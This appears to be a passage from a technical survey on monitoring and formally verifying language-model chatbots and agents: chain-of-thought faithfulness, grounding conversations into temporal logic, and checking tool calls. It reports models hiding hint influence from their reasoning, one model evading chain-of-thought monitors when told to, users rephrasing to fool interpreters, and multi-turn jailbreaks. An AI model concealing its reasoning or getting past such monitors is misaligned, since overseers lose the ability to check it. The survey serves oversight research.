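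With an end-to-end language model, it is hard even to estimate how often the interpretation matches what the user meant. The developer of a classifier can compare its labels with those of human annotators. An end-to-end model produces only a reply, with no labels, and "Done!" fits a request for (3, 5) as well as one for (3, 4). The model may misunderstand far fewer messages than a classifier would, but developers can't count its errors in the same way.

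The reply also depends directly on the user's wording. Karvonen and colleagues give a neat example. Their pipeline asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11. The model misstated this range in 26 of 30 responses, apparently because the names `max` and `min` suggest a different one. Renaming them `a` and `b` doesn't change what the function does, but it reduced the errors to 1 in 30 responses. A structured request to explain the script would be the same in both cases. So approving the factory request to add a robot at (3, 5) doesn't establish how the model will respond to a particular wording of it.

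The reply has no fixed meaning either. "The robot is now at (3, 5)" sounds like a completed action, but this model has no connection to the factory floor, so nothing has happened. Another reply might be "(3, 5) was taken, so I've put it a little to the left." That reply contains a report of an occupied position, a change to the request and a claim that something was added, and the monitor would need a way to tell which of these counts as `added`.

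### Printing an intent beside the reply

One apparent remedy is to tell the model to print a structured request before each reply:

```
{ "intent": "add_object", "horizontal": 3, "vertical": 5 }
```

This makes a record available as data, and software can restrict the intent to a fixed list. The model can still read the user's message while it writes the reply, though, so the formula becomes:

`reply = h(messages, records, d)`

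A record *governs* the reply if the chatbot computes the reply from the record without going back to the message. It *accompanies* the reply if the model prints it but can work out the reply some other way. If the model prints the intent after the reply, the printed intent can't have influenced that reply.

Suppose (3, 5) is occupied, and the model prints (3, 4) in the record, but its reply to the user puts the robot at (3, 5). The monitor approves the addition because nothing bans (3, 4). When a pipeline makes this mistake, Unity also receives (3, 4), so the monitor has at least checked the addition that takes place, whereas with the language model it has checked one that appears only in the record.

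In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of separation occurs. In one of their four tasks, a model marks a student's chemistry answer by filling in a list of true-or-false items, each worth a set number of points, and then gives a grade. The grade should follow from the list by addition. The researchers checked whether it did, then changed entries in the list, showed the model the edited list with the same chemistry answer, and asked for the grade again. If the list determines the grade, the new grade should match the edited list.

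The researchers tested 12 open models. On three of the four tasks, the share of cases that passed the first check was on average about 18 to 23 percentage points higher than the share that passed both. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the largest gap, on a task of predicting the output of short programs. The model first wrote out the value of each variable step by step. Its prediction matched its own steps in 74% of cases, but only 16% also passed after the researchers altered a value. The model still had access to the program and seems to have worked out the answer from that instead. In the grading task, where the list is much more useful for reaching the answer, the same model's gap was 13 points.

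Ignoring an edited record can be sensible. If the list marks a correct step as wrong, a careful examiner would trust the student's answer instead. The grade might then be better, but anyone who had approved the list would not have approved that grade.

Stronger instructions did little. When the prompt described the record as the most authoritative evidence, the share of fact-checking cases in which Qwen-3 8B passed both checks fell from 31% to 21%. Having a separate program compute the result from the record worked much better, reducing the gap to less than three points in most combinations of model and task. Part of the original gap therefore came from difficulty in calculating the result. But this arrangement also changes the record's role, because the program never reads the student's answer and so the record determines the grade, as in a pipeline. Tool calls, in which a language model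 hands a structured instruction to other software, rely on the same idea.

The models in this study are modest by current standards, and the Qwen models had their built-in reasoning switched off. Newer models may follow their records more closely, but this would have to be shown by measuring their behaviour, since their design doesn't guarantee it.

### How verification researchers describe the gap

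Gatti and colleagues restrict their framework to chatbots with intents and leave other chatbots for future work. They write that intents "may be unavailable" in generative chatbots, where machine learning makes the decisions. They are mainly concerned that the monitor would have no intents to read.

Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, treats language models as "opaque components" whose outputs a monitor supervises. Ferrando considers formal verification before deployment impractical because of this opacity. A monitor can observe the outputs and a few internal signals such as probabilities, but not the full state of the model's reasoning. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, reaches a similar conclusion about whole systems that contain a large language model, and says that runtime verification can complement advance proofs but can't replace them.

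Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026) point out in *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification* that the missing record matters for replies as well as requests. Older software agents, including those in the hospital assistant, store their beliefs and goals explicitly. A language model has "no explicit representation of commitments, beliefs, or intentions" for a verifier to rely on. If it tells a user "I'll keep (3, 5) free for the new press", no variable stores the promise. Even a model that has followed a dialogue protocol so far may depart from it in the next turn. Nieves and colleagues propose formal dialogue verification as the answer, but list reliably mapping real conversations to formal dialogue states as an open challenge.

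The position paper, which reports no experiments, attributes much of the problem to models being "erratic". This confuses inconsistency with the lack of a record of the model's commitments. A model that never contradicted itself would be easier to trust, but a verifier would still have no such record to check.

### The classifier is a neural network too

A sceptic might say that none of this explains why Rasa should count as verifiable when a language model doesn't, since Rasa's intent classifier can be just as unreadable and also makes mistakes.

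Both a chatbot with a classifier and an end-to-end language model generally depend on testing to show that they interpret requests correctly. The proofs by Casadio and colleagues covered only a small network inside limited regions. But in the chatbot with a classifier, everything after the classifier runs only on its label and values, which a developer can read. If the factory chatbot knows three kinds of object and nine positions, there are 27 possible requests to add an object at a stated position, and a developer could list them all. A language model that picks 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^100 possible replies.

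Replacing the classifier with a much larger language model, as Rasa has done, needn't harm verification as long as the model only fills in the record and ordinary code does the rest. The factory rules then still apply, and they may work better because fewer records will be wrong. Verification gets harder when the same network also writes the reply from the original message.

### Checking outputs without explaining them

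A monitor can supervise a system that nobody understands, so Ferrando's 2025 paper proposes several layers of monitoring for language models. The simplest looks for forbidden words or patterns in the output. For example, a rule that no reply may contain a 16-digit card number works on any model, however opaque. Ferrando's later design for AI agents checks operations before they take effect, and it doesn't verify the model's reasoning either.

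This works well for rules about strings and operations, but rules about what a reply means are harder to check. For example, the chatbot must not announce an object at an occupied position. "The robot is at (3, 5)" breaks this rule if something is already there, but so might "It's where you asked" or "Same spot as last time". The monitor needs to recognise all three replies as `added` with the coordinates 3 and 5.

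The factory monitor failed Ferrando's condition for an exact monitor because two different requests could look identical to it. A monitor that receives the full text of a conversation trivially satisfies the condition for any rule about that text, since it can tell any two different texts apart. Ferrando stresses, however, that the condition is about information and doesn't supply a method for building the monitor. The verdict is easy to compute from a pipeline's record, though that record may have lost what the user said. The full text keeps every word, but nobody knows how to write a formal function that gets the right verdict from every possible wording. Grounding, which maps free text to formal statements, is meant to fill this gap, but it brings back an interpreter that can make mistakes.

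Some claims in a reply remain unreliable even when the monitor interprets them correctly. One of Ferrando's examples is an agent that responds to computer incidents and needs approval before it applies a fix. The model's statement that someone has approved the fix is not evidence of approval, so the monitor has to get the approval for that specific incident from a trusted source.

### The model's written reasoning as the record

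Many current models produce what looks like a ready-made record by writing out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this text "pre-interpreted" because it is already in sentences people can read, but warns that it is often an inaccurate account of what happens inside the model.

A model's reasoning text isn't always available. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gave several models 100 prompts designed to draw out their reasoning. On 99 of them, GPT-5 gave the answer but declined to share its reasoning, which the other models did not do. The paper based this category of response on a close reading of GPT-5's own responses, which probably inflates the contrast, but the provider clearly can keep the reasoning from whoever runs the monitor.

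Where the reasoning is available, it still has to govern the answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, express the main requirement in terms of probability. If `P` is the prompt, `C` the chain of thought and `A` the answer, then:

`I(P; A | C) ≈ 0`

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much more the prompt reveals about the answer once the reasoning is known. A value close to zero means that the prompt influences the answer almost entirely through the reasoning, while a value well above zero means that some of its influence bypasses the reasoning. Jia and colleagues also require that the reasoning be informative enough to predict the answer and that changing the reasoning change the answer.

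Researchers usually test for shortcuts by planting a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They keep the cases in which the hint changes the model's answer and check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. Jia and colleagues found that it did in 89.4% of these cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. They also trained models in ways that discourage shortcuts, for example by preventing the answer from drawing directly on the prompt during training updates. This training made the reasoning more informative about shortcuts. But this block applies only during training, so the finished model can still draw directly on the prompt.

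*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a larger test of 12 open-weight reasoning models, with six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged the hint that had changed their answer in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the exact figures depend on the method. Even the best model left out the hint's influence about one time in ten, which is similar to the error rate of the intent classifiers. But a wrong intent in a pipeline still determines what the chatbot does, whereas here the hint changed the answer and is missing from the record.

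A chatbot may also pick up hints when it looks up a customer's emails or notes, and adjust its answer to the preferences it finds there. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, using 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. All 15 stated their decision to follow a preference less often when it came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material than when a summary spelled it out.

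Gema and colleagues then had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, detect answers that had followed a preference. They scored it by the probability that it would rank such a conversation above one without the behaviour, so guessing would score 0.5. With the reasoning included, it scored 0.71 to 0.73. Including the reasoning raised the score by only 0.010 to 0.019 when the preference was in the user's message, and did not detectably improve it when the preference came from a tool. Most of what this monitor could detect was already in the conversation and the answer. The reasoning helped a weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, slightly more.

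Written reasoning seems more reliable on hard problems. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) assessed whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the same answer. Several leading models did well on both measures in challenging benchmarks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research that helps to explain why difficulty matters. Reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, but a model can also keep writing long after it has settled on one. Written reasoning may therefore be least reliable as a record for simple requests such as "Add a robot in position (3, 5)", which need almost no working out and make up most of what the pipeline chatbots handle.

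A correct answer doesn't show that the model's reasoning was faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between how faithful a model's reasoning was overall and whether its answer was right.

Written reasoning can still help a monitor catch bad replies. If the model writes that (3, 5) is occupied and that it will announce the robot there anyway, the monitor has good reason to stop the reply. Innocent-looking reasoning is a much weaker reason to let a reply through, and it may be getting weaker. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes could. OpenAI still wants to preserve this kind of monitoring but concludes that auditors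 also need other methods.

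## Turning free conversation back into checkable statements

Software can try to reconstruct the missing structured requests from the text of a conversation. Most attempts have two stages. In the first, called grounding, an interpreter, usually another language model, labels each message with the propositions it makes true, such as "the user has confirmed the booking". In the second, a monitor or logic solver checks those propositions against formal rules.

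A language model could both label the events in a conversation and check them against rules, but it is worse at checking. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) tested language models as judges of whether a sequence of events obeyed rules about order. Their accuracy fell as the relevant events moved further apart and as the number of rules or propositions grew. The paper's own system, TRAC, uses a monitor for checking instead. The researchers didn't run TRAC in this test because it makes no mistakes if its labels are correct. That guarantee is a good reason to separate the two stages, but it doesn't establish how often the labels are correct.

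### Looking back from each message

Cohen and colleagues introduced TemporalGuard in 2026. According to *SoK*, it treats the conversation as a trace, maps each message to propositions and checks them against policies written in past-time temporal logic. The `until` in the earlier restaurant rule depends on later messages, so its verdict can remain undecided for a long time. Past-time operators depend only on the conversation up to the current point (*CaMeLoT*, 2026), so the monitor can give a definite verdict on each reply before the chatbot sends it.

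Two operators are enough for a useful policy:

- `Y p`, "previously p", is true at a message if `p` was true at the message immediately before. It is always false at the first message.
- `p S q`, "p since q", is true if `q` was true at this message or an earlier one, and `p` has been true at every message after that.

In everyday English, "previously" can mean any earlier time. Logicians call that "once" and can write it as `true S p`.

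Unlike the earlier booking rule, this past-time policy requires a new confirmation for each booking:

`booked → Y (¬booked S confirm)`

Whenever the chatbot announces a booking, the user must already have confirmed, with no other booking since. The monitor doesn't have to reread the conversation to check this. If `s` stands for `¬booked S confirm`, the monitor can update it from one message to the next:

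`s(now) = confirm or (not booked and s(before))`

Here is the policy on an invented trace of five messages:

| Message | `confirm` | `booked` | `s` | `Y s` | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The chatbot offers Friday at seven | false | false | false | false | holds |
| 2. The user says to go ahead | true | false | true | false | holds |
| 3. The chatbot says Friday is booked | false | true | false | true | holds |
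| 4. The user asks for the same on Saturday | false | false | false | false | holds |
| 5. The chatbot says Saturday is booked | false | true | false | false | violated |

An interpreter might reasonably label message 4 `confirm`, because the user has plainly asked for a table, even though they haven't accepted an offer for Saturday. The policy would then hold at message 5. Whoever writes the policy has to define for the interpreter what counts as a confirmation.

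The policy also has no variables, unlike rules in the Runtime Monitoring Language. The chatbot could book Saturday after the user confirmed Friday without violating the policy, unless the developer adds separate propositions for each day. Past-time logic can only refer to the present and past, so it can't require the chatbot to eventually answer a question.

Rules about safety are harder to write than rules about bookings. *SpecGuard* (2026) monitors conversations for jailbreaks spread over several messages, in which a user tries to talk a model into ignoring its restrictions. Overly broad rules penalise harmless conversations about sensitive topics, while overly narrow ones miss attacks built from innocent-looking messages. The paper also states that nobody had applied runtime verification to a language model's conversational behaviour before, but this overlooks TemporalGuard.

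### Tracking what a reply rests on

A booking policy needs only a few propositions, all chosen in advance, but in a long discussion people keep making new claims and withdrawing old ones. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a language model's next reply still rests on claims accepted in the conversation.

The Interpreter, a language model, translates each message into one or more of eight operations: reporting an observation, proposing a hypothesis, supporting one, undermining one, revising a claim, settling a matter, asking a question and raising a new consideration. A conventional program then updates a dependency map, which records what each claim depends on and whether it still stands.

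In one test conversation, a team is designing a tool for editing documents together. Alice chooses a design based on Yjs, a library for shared editing, on three assumptions: documents will stay short, people will edit in bursts, and nobody has confirmed a need for long-running documents. Later, the third assumption changes. If the model then begins a reply with "Since we're using Yjs", the checker follows the links from that decision to its assumptions, finds that one no longer holds, and reports the reply as ungrounded. A separate decision about access control doesn't depend on these assumptions, so it is unaffected.

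He and colleagues prove that this walk through the map gives the right answer for the recorded links, in time proportional to the size of the map. The "linear-time" in the paper's title refers to the walk, not to building the map. For a 6,000-token stream of facts, the Interpreter used 96,600 tokens, about 16 for every token in the stream. The proof also assumes that the reply is already matched to a record in the map. If the match is wrong, the checker examines the wrong claim, and a reply with no match counts as ungrounded even if it is true.

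Most of the experiments test the map as a memory for answering questions. The main baseline is retrieval, which searches the conversation for relevant passages and gives them to the model. These are the results with GPT-4o answering:

| Task | Retrieval | Dependency map |
|---|---|---|
| Seven questions in a row, with a change to the facts before each | 24.2% all correct | 34.8% all correct |
| Questions about one fact, where later facts replace many earlier ones | 95.0% correct | 97.8% correct |
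| Questions that combine several such facts | 13.0% correct | 73.8% correct |

In these runs, the benchmarks supplied the changes in structured form. On the first task, having the Interpreter extract them from raw text changed the results by at most about two percentage points. The map is clearly useful as a memory, but these scores don't measure how often the checker accepts an ungrounded reply or rejects a good one.

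A smaller experiment comes closer to that question. In each of 64 scenarios, He and colleagues withdrew a premise and looked for every step that depended on it. Following a correct map of the dependencies found exactly the right steps in all 64. GPT-4o also did so in all 64 when given only the relevant chain of reasoning, and in 61 when given a 51,000-token record. Following the map is much faster, but it was hardly more accurate in this test.

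The Interpreter's accuracy varies a lot with the kind of text. On the first task in the table, it recorded a removal in 4,355 of the 4,361 steps that withdrew a relevant premise. Ordinary discussion was much harder. In a 13-turn conversation between engineers tracing a software fault, Claude Sonnet 4, the interpreter with the best overall score, got the full set of operations right for 63% of turns, but only 30% for the four turns that changed what the engineers believed or were considering. GPT-4o scored 52% overall and 50% on those four. A partly wrong set of operations doesn't necessarily ruin the map, but accuracy on those four turns matters most for checking.

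### Checking answers against an expert's rules

Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RvLLM*, check a model's answers against specialist knowledge. An expert writes rules using predicates, each with a description in English. A Singapore railway regulation against chewing gum becomes:

`InRailway(x) ⇒ ¬ChewGum(x)`

A language model called the perception agent reads the text and marks each predicate true, false or unknown for each person. In one example, Alex is chewing gum on a train when the gum flies out and lands on a stranger. Both people are on railway premises, where chewing gum is banned, so the system reports a violation by Alex. For the stranger, `ChewGum` is unknown, and the system uses the same rule to infer that the stranger isn't chewing gum. That inference is odd, because the regulation restricts what passengers may do and doesn't describe what they are doing.

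Inference is more helpful in arithmetic. If a model's output treats 15.12 as greater than 15.2, a rule about multiplying both sides by a positive number implies that 151.2 is greater than 152. RvLLM then queries the model on whether this is true. An answer of no contradicts the earlier output, but the check would miss the error if the model made the same mistake again.

Zhang and colleagues tested the railway rules on 304 short scenarios, of which 280 contained violations. The baseline was each language model working alone:

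| Model | Violations found alone | Violations found with RvLLM | False alarms alone | False alarms with RvLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.7% | 81.1% | 4.3% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37.0% | 87.2% | 0% | 17.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.3% | 94.0% | 13.0% | 17.4% |

The combined system reports a violation if either the model or RvLLM finds one, so it can't find fewer than the model alone, but the gains are still impressively large. The false-alarm rates are rough estimates because only 24 scenarios were safe. Zhang and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms mainly to mistakes by the perception agent.

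In the arithmetic test, each model compared 100 pairs of numbers. RvLLM missed only four wrong answers across all the models it could process. It couldn't process any of the answers from the smallest Qwen model, and seven of its ten alarms for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model were false.

A third test shows how much RvLLM's results depend on the interpreter. The smallest Qwen model solved 23 mathematical inequalities incorrectly. With the same solutions and the same expert's rules, RvLLM caught 12 of these errors when DeepSeek-V3 did the grounding, but only five when Qwen 2.5 32B did.

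### Translating a policy and an answer into logic

Writing rules by hand takes time; one researcher needed three days to encode 31 railway regulations for RvLLM. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to translate the policy document as well as the chatbot's answer. Amazon offers the system commercially as Automated Reasoning checks, or ARc. A later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, reports more detailed tests.

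Their example is a park's admission policy. Entry costs $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay part of the price with credits, which cost $0.60 each and are worth $1, but using credits limits the discount to 25%. A 10% tax applies to the money actually spent. A senior with $35.40 asks about a low-season visit, and the chatbot says this isn't enough. The cost depends on whether the visitor buys credits:

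```
without credits:  (37.50 × 0.60 + 10) × 1.10 = 35.75
with 15 credits:  (37.50 × 0.75 + 10 − 15 + 9) × 1.10 = 35.34
```

So the visitor can get in by buying credits. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer to be correct.

ARc translates the policy into rules such as `(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))`, which sets the low-season fee at 75% of the base fee. It splits the conversation into premises `P` (a senior, the low season, $35.40) and a conclusion `C` (no entry). With `M` for the policy rules, a solver then looks for one of four results:

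| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Valid | `M` and `P` together imply `C` |
| Invalid | `M` and `P` together imply not-`C` |
| Satisfiable | they imply neither |
| Impossible | `P` contradicts `M` |

The park answer is satisfiable, because the question doesn't specify whether the visitor will buy credits. ARc returns one scenario in which the answer is right and one in which it is wrong, and the chatbot can use them to correct itself.

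To reduce grounding errors, three language models translate the same conversation. The solver compares what the translations mean, so they can agree even if their formulas differ. By default, ARc gives a verdict on the answer only if all three translations agree, and otherwise reports the translation as ambiguous.

An and colleagues tested ARc on 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, three times each. Of the 1,689 decisions, 1,131 concerned valid answers:

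| Method | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Valid answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% |
| Three language-model judges agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 32.4% |
| One language-model judge with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 55.0% |

"Soundness" has an unusual meaning here: the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, including the many decisions in which ARc approved nothing. A checker that rejected every answer would score 100%. ARc approved 179 answers and was wrong about ten of them, or 5.6%, so the 99.4% is not the chance that an approved answer is right. The single judge with extended reasoning was wrong in 7.3% of its approvals, but it approved nearly four times as many valid answers.

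An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstaining. They chose it because a company with thousands of conversations a day wants to know how likely any request is to be wrongly approved. Sending most answers to a person may well be worthwhile for refunds or loans, but it would make little sense for a chatbot with no staff to review them.

The translated policy can also be wrong. One airline's policy denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but a later section makes an exception for those who were denied boarding. ARc translated these as two contradictory rules, so it marked a question about denied boarding as impossible. After people spent several hours fixing such problems, wrong approvals on 62 test cases fell from two to none, and the share of valid answers approved rose from 25.0% to 45.5%. Only 18 of those cases called for a rejection,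 so the true rate of wrong approvals among such cases could still be as high as 15%. Larger policies would need far more review, since one 274-page document produced 1,467 rules.

### Arguments as formal moves

Nieves and colleagues propose checking whether the arguments a model makes over a whole dialogue are consistent with one another and with a set of requirements. Their method, formal dialogue verification, represents each contribution as a move consisting of the agent, the type of act and its content. An agent can open a topic, assert an argument or close the dialogue. An argument `⟨S, c⟩` consists of supporting statements `S` and a conclusion `c`.

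A verification agent can question the language model directly or observe its conversation with a person. A translation function `f` then turns each assertion into a rule:

`f(⟨agent, assert, ⟨S, c⟩⟩) = {S ⇝ c}`

The arrow means that the conclusion follows from the support. Together, these rules form the dialogue theory `Σ_D`. The protocol theory `Σ_P` contains the rules of the dialogue, and the property theory `Σ_V` contains the behaviour that the verifier requires. The dialogue passes if the three together don't lead to a contradiction, written `⊥`:

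`Σ_P ∪ Σ_D ∪ Σ_V ⊬ ⊥`

Their example has four moves:

| Move | Added to the dialogue theory |
|---|---|
| The verifier opens topic `T` | nothing |
| The model asserts that `q` follows from `p` | `p ⇝ q` |
| The model asserts that `r` follows from `q` | `q ⇝ r` |
| The verifier closes the dialogue | nothing |

If `Σ_V` requires that `r` not follow from `p`, the test fails, although neither assertion breaks that requirement by itself. Suppose `p` is "the guest paid the cheapest rate", `q` is "the guest may change the dates" and `r` is "the guest may cancel for free". A hotel chatbot could make the two assertions several minutes apart, and a check of individual messages would miss that together they promise free cancellation to guests who paid the cheapest rate.

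A failed test doesn't show whether the model contradicted itself or broke the protocol, or whether the requirement is too strict. The function `f` also starts from assertions already divided into support and conclusion, so it leaves out the hardest part of grounding. Since the proposal is untested, it has no error rate to compare with those of the other systems.

### How grounding errors add up

Suppose an interpreter grounds each message correctly with probability 0.98, and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets a whole 20-message conversation right is:

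`0.98^20 ≈ 0.67`

About a third of conversations would contain at least one error. For 50-message conversations, the chance of having no errors falls to 36%. The interpreter would need to be about 99.7% accurate on each message to get through 95% of 20-message conversations without error.

Under a strict policy, most errors can change the verdict. The five-message booking trace contains ten truth values, two for each message. Flipping any one of four hides the real violation at message 5, and flipping any one of another four causes a false alarm. Flipping either of the remaining two, the values of `confirm` at messages 1 and 5, does no harm. In a longer conversation with fewer relevant events, a larger share of errors would be harmless.

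Treating the interpreter's errors as independent is also a simplification. An interpreter that misunderstands a user's way of speaking will probably do so repeatedly, which concentrates errors in fewer conversations. A user trying to evade the monitor can rephrase a message until the interpreter misreads it. Average accuracy on ordinary messages is a poor guide to how often the interpreter will misread that user.

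### Voting, abstaining and asking

One remedy is to ground each message several times. If three interpreters are each right 98% of the time and err independently, a majority vote gets every message right in about 98% of 20-message conversations. Requiring all three to agree would make undetected errors rarer still, but all three would be right on every message in only about 30% of those conversations.

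Real translators don't make independent errors, so these figures are too optimistic. With one translation, ARc wrongly approved 27 of 1,689 answers, or 1.6%. If three translators made such errors independently, they would almost never all be wrong about the same answer. Yet with three, ten wrong approvals remained. Either the translators tend to misread the same sentences, or the mistakes are in the policy rules, which all three use and which adding a fourth translator wouldn't fix.

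The booking monitor could also abstain when the interpreters disagree, marking `confirm` as unknown and holding back the reply. For monitors that use language models to predict events, Ferrando similarly recommends discarding unreliable predictions and returning to ordinary monitoring. Abstaining is safe but can make a chatbot tiresome to use.

ARc reduces rejections by sending its feedback to a language model, which revises the answer and resubmits it. On policies from six businesses, three rounds raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. But repeated attempts also give a wrong answer more chances to be approved. In another test, with up to ten rounds, ARc approved 23.6% of the final answers, and a panel of three language-model judges rejected more than two-fifths of those. This is a reason to measure errors again after revision, although the judges' rejection rate isn't ARc's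 true error rate because they make mistakes too.

The chatbot can also ask the user, who knows what the message meant. Language models seldom do this on their own. In a study of real conversations cited by He and colleagues, models asked for clarification roughly a third as often as people did. The developer can instead have ordinary code send "Shall I book Saturday at seven?" whenever `confirm` is unknown. A short answer to a fixed question is easier to interpret than free conversation, and a button needs no interpretation because pressing it produces `confirm` directly. The monitor can likewise take `booked` from the software that makes the reservation instead of from the model's announcement.

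## Checking the tool calls and commands that language models emit

To book a table or move money, a language model has to send other software an instruction in a format that the software can read. A monitor can check this instruction without interpreting any English, so it can serve the same purpose as the intent in a pipeline chatbot.

### From text to tool call

A tool call names a function and supplies its arguments, as in `refund(order=17, amount=40)`. The developer gives the model a list of available functions. A program called the runtime looks for a call in whatever the model writes. If it finds one, it runs the function and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. Otherwise, the text goes to the user. Developers usually call a language model set up this way an agent.

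The refund software works only from the tool call and never reads the customer's message, so the call determines the action. But the model's reply doesn't depend on the call, and the model can write "I've refunded order 17" without having called anything.

A model may also write a call that no software can read, for example with a bracket missing. Constrained decoding prevents this. Before each token is picked, a program works out which tokens could continue a valid call and sets the probability of all others to zero. Suppose the factory chatbot used a language model that had to choose one of three functions, and a user asked "Would a robot fit at (3, 5)?" With invented numbers, and treating each function name as a single token:

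| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| `add_object` | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| `add_relative` | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| `remove_object` | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| anything else | 0.60 | 0 |

The model will now most likely add a robot, a mistake that an intent classifier without a fallback could also make. Constrained decoding guarantees that a call has the right form, but the call may still be inappropriate.

### A language model in front of a dialogue manager

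Some chatbots use a language model only to produce such instructions and leave the rest to a conventional dialogue manager. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (2024) describes one such design, which the company Rasa adopted under the name CALM when it moved away from intents. CALM was still Rasa's main design in late 2026.

The model reads the conversation and writes a list of commands. Rasa's *LLM Command Generators* gives the example of a user who answers a yes/no question with "yes. Oh what's my balance?" The output is:

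```
[SetSlot(slot_name, True), StartFlow("check_balance")]
```

A classifier that assigned one intent to each message would lose half of this. The dialogue manager then carries out the commands by following flows, step-by-step procedures the developer wrote in advance. According to Rasa's *dialogue understanding*, commands can use only existing flows and knowledge bases, so the model can't invent a new procedure. Developers can also keep an old-style intent classifier alongside the model. If the two issue commands to start different flows, the classifier's command takes precedence.

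This restores most of what the factory monitor relied on. A monitor could read `StartFlow` and `SetSlot` as events, and a model checker could search the flows for dead ends, as in the hotel example. By default, the replies are templates too. But the command no longer determines what the user reads when a language model rephrases the replies, which is an option in Rasa, or when the `search and reply` command generates an answer from a knowledge base.

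The commands can still be wrong. In one of its prompts, Rasa instructs the model not to validate the values it extracts, because the system will deal with errors later. A later check can reject a date that doesn't exist, but not a plausible date that the user never gave.

### Rules for sequences of calls

Agents have more freedom than this because the model decides which function to call next. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Agent-C, which checks every proposed call against formal rules before the call runs.

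Each event in Agent-C's trace records the function called, its arguments, its output and some of the outside system's state just before the call, such as who owns an order. Developers write rules with five predicates. `Forall` and `Exists` restrict the arguments of calls to one function, while `Before`, `After` and `Seq` concern the order in which calls happen. For example, an `After` rule can require the agent to close every file it opens.

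A rule that the agent must verify a customer's identity before a refund could look like this. It adapts a rule from the paper about reading order details, with shorter names:

```
Before(
  refund(order = o), True,
  f: find_user(email = .*),
  output(f) == state(owner(o)))
```

The first line inside the brackets picks out the calls that the rule restricts, and `True` means that it applies to all of them. The next line names the call that must have come earlier, with any email address. The last line requires the user found by that earlier call to be the owner of the order. Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic, which can make statements about all steps or some step of the trace:

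```
∀t. tool(t) = refund →
    ∃t' < t. tool(t') = find_user ∧ output(t') = owner(t)
```

Here `owner(t)` is the owner of the order named in the call at step `t`. In words, every refund needs an earlier lookup that returned the order's owner.

Agent-C adds each proposed call to the trace and passes the trace and the rule to Z3, a program that decides whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. The call may run only if some continuation of the trace would satisfy the rule. Suppose that order 17 belongs to Sofia and order 23 to Mia:

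| Proposed call | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `refund(order=17)` | reject | there is no earlier lookup |
| `find_user(email=…)`, which returns Sofia | allow | the rule doesn't restrict lookups |
| `refund(order=17)` | allow | the lookup returned the owner |
| `refund(order=23)` | reject | no lookup has returned Mia |

No later step can make the first call valid, because the formula requires a lookup at an earlier step. But under an `After` rule, an agent that has opened a file may still close it, so Agent-C can't tell whether the rule is broken until the agent tries to finish. If the file is still open then, Agent-C ends the run in an error state. It can report the missing call but can't force the model to make it.

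Agent-C keeps rejected calls out of the trace, so one bad request doesn't make the verdict permanently false, as it did with the factory monitor. If the model's weights are public, Agent-C deletes the rejected call's tokens and generates again from that point. Commercial services don't provide the probabilities needed for this, so with them Agent-C resends the whole prompt. If several attempts fail, it records an error message that the model can read at the next step.

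Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C allows keeps the trace compliant, whichever model produced it. If Z3 can't decide within two minutes, Agent-C rejects the call, so a hard formula can cause a delay but not a violation. The proof assumes that no other program changes the order database in the meantime, which resembles Ferrando's condition that checks and effects happen one at a time. It also assumes that the developer's lookup functions are correct.

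And it says nothing about whether the rule is a good one. In this rule, anyone who knows Sofia's email address counts as Sofia.

### What 100% conformance costs

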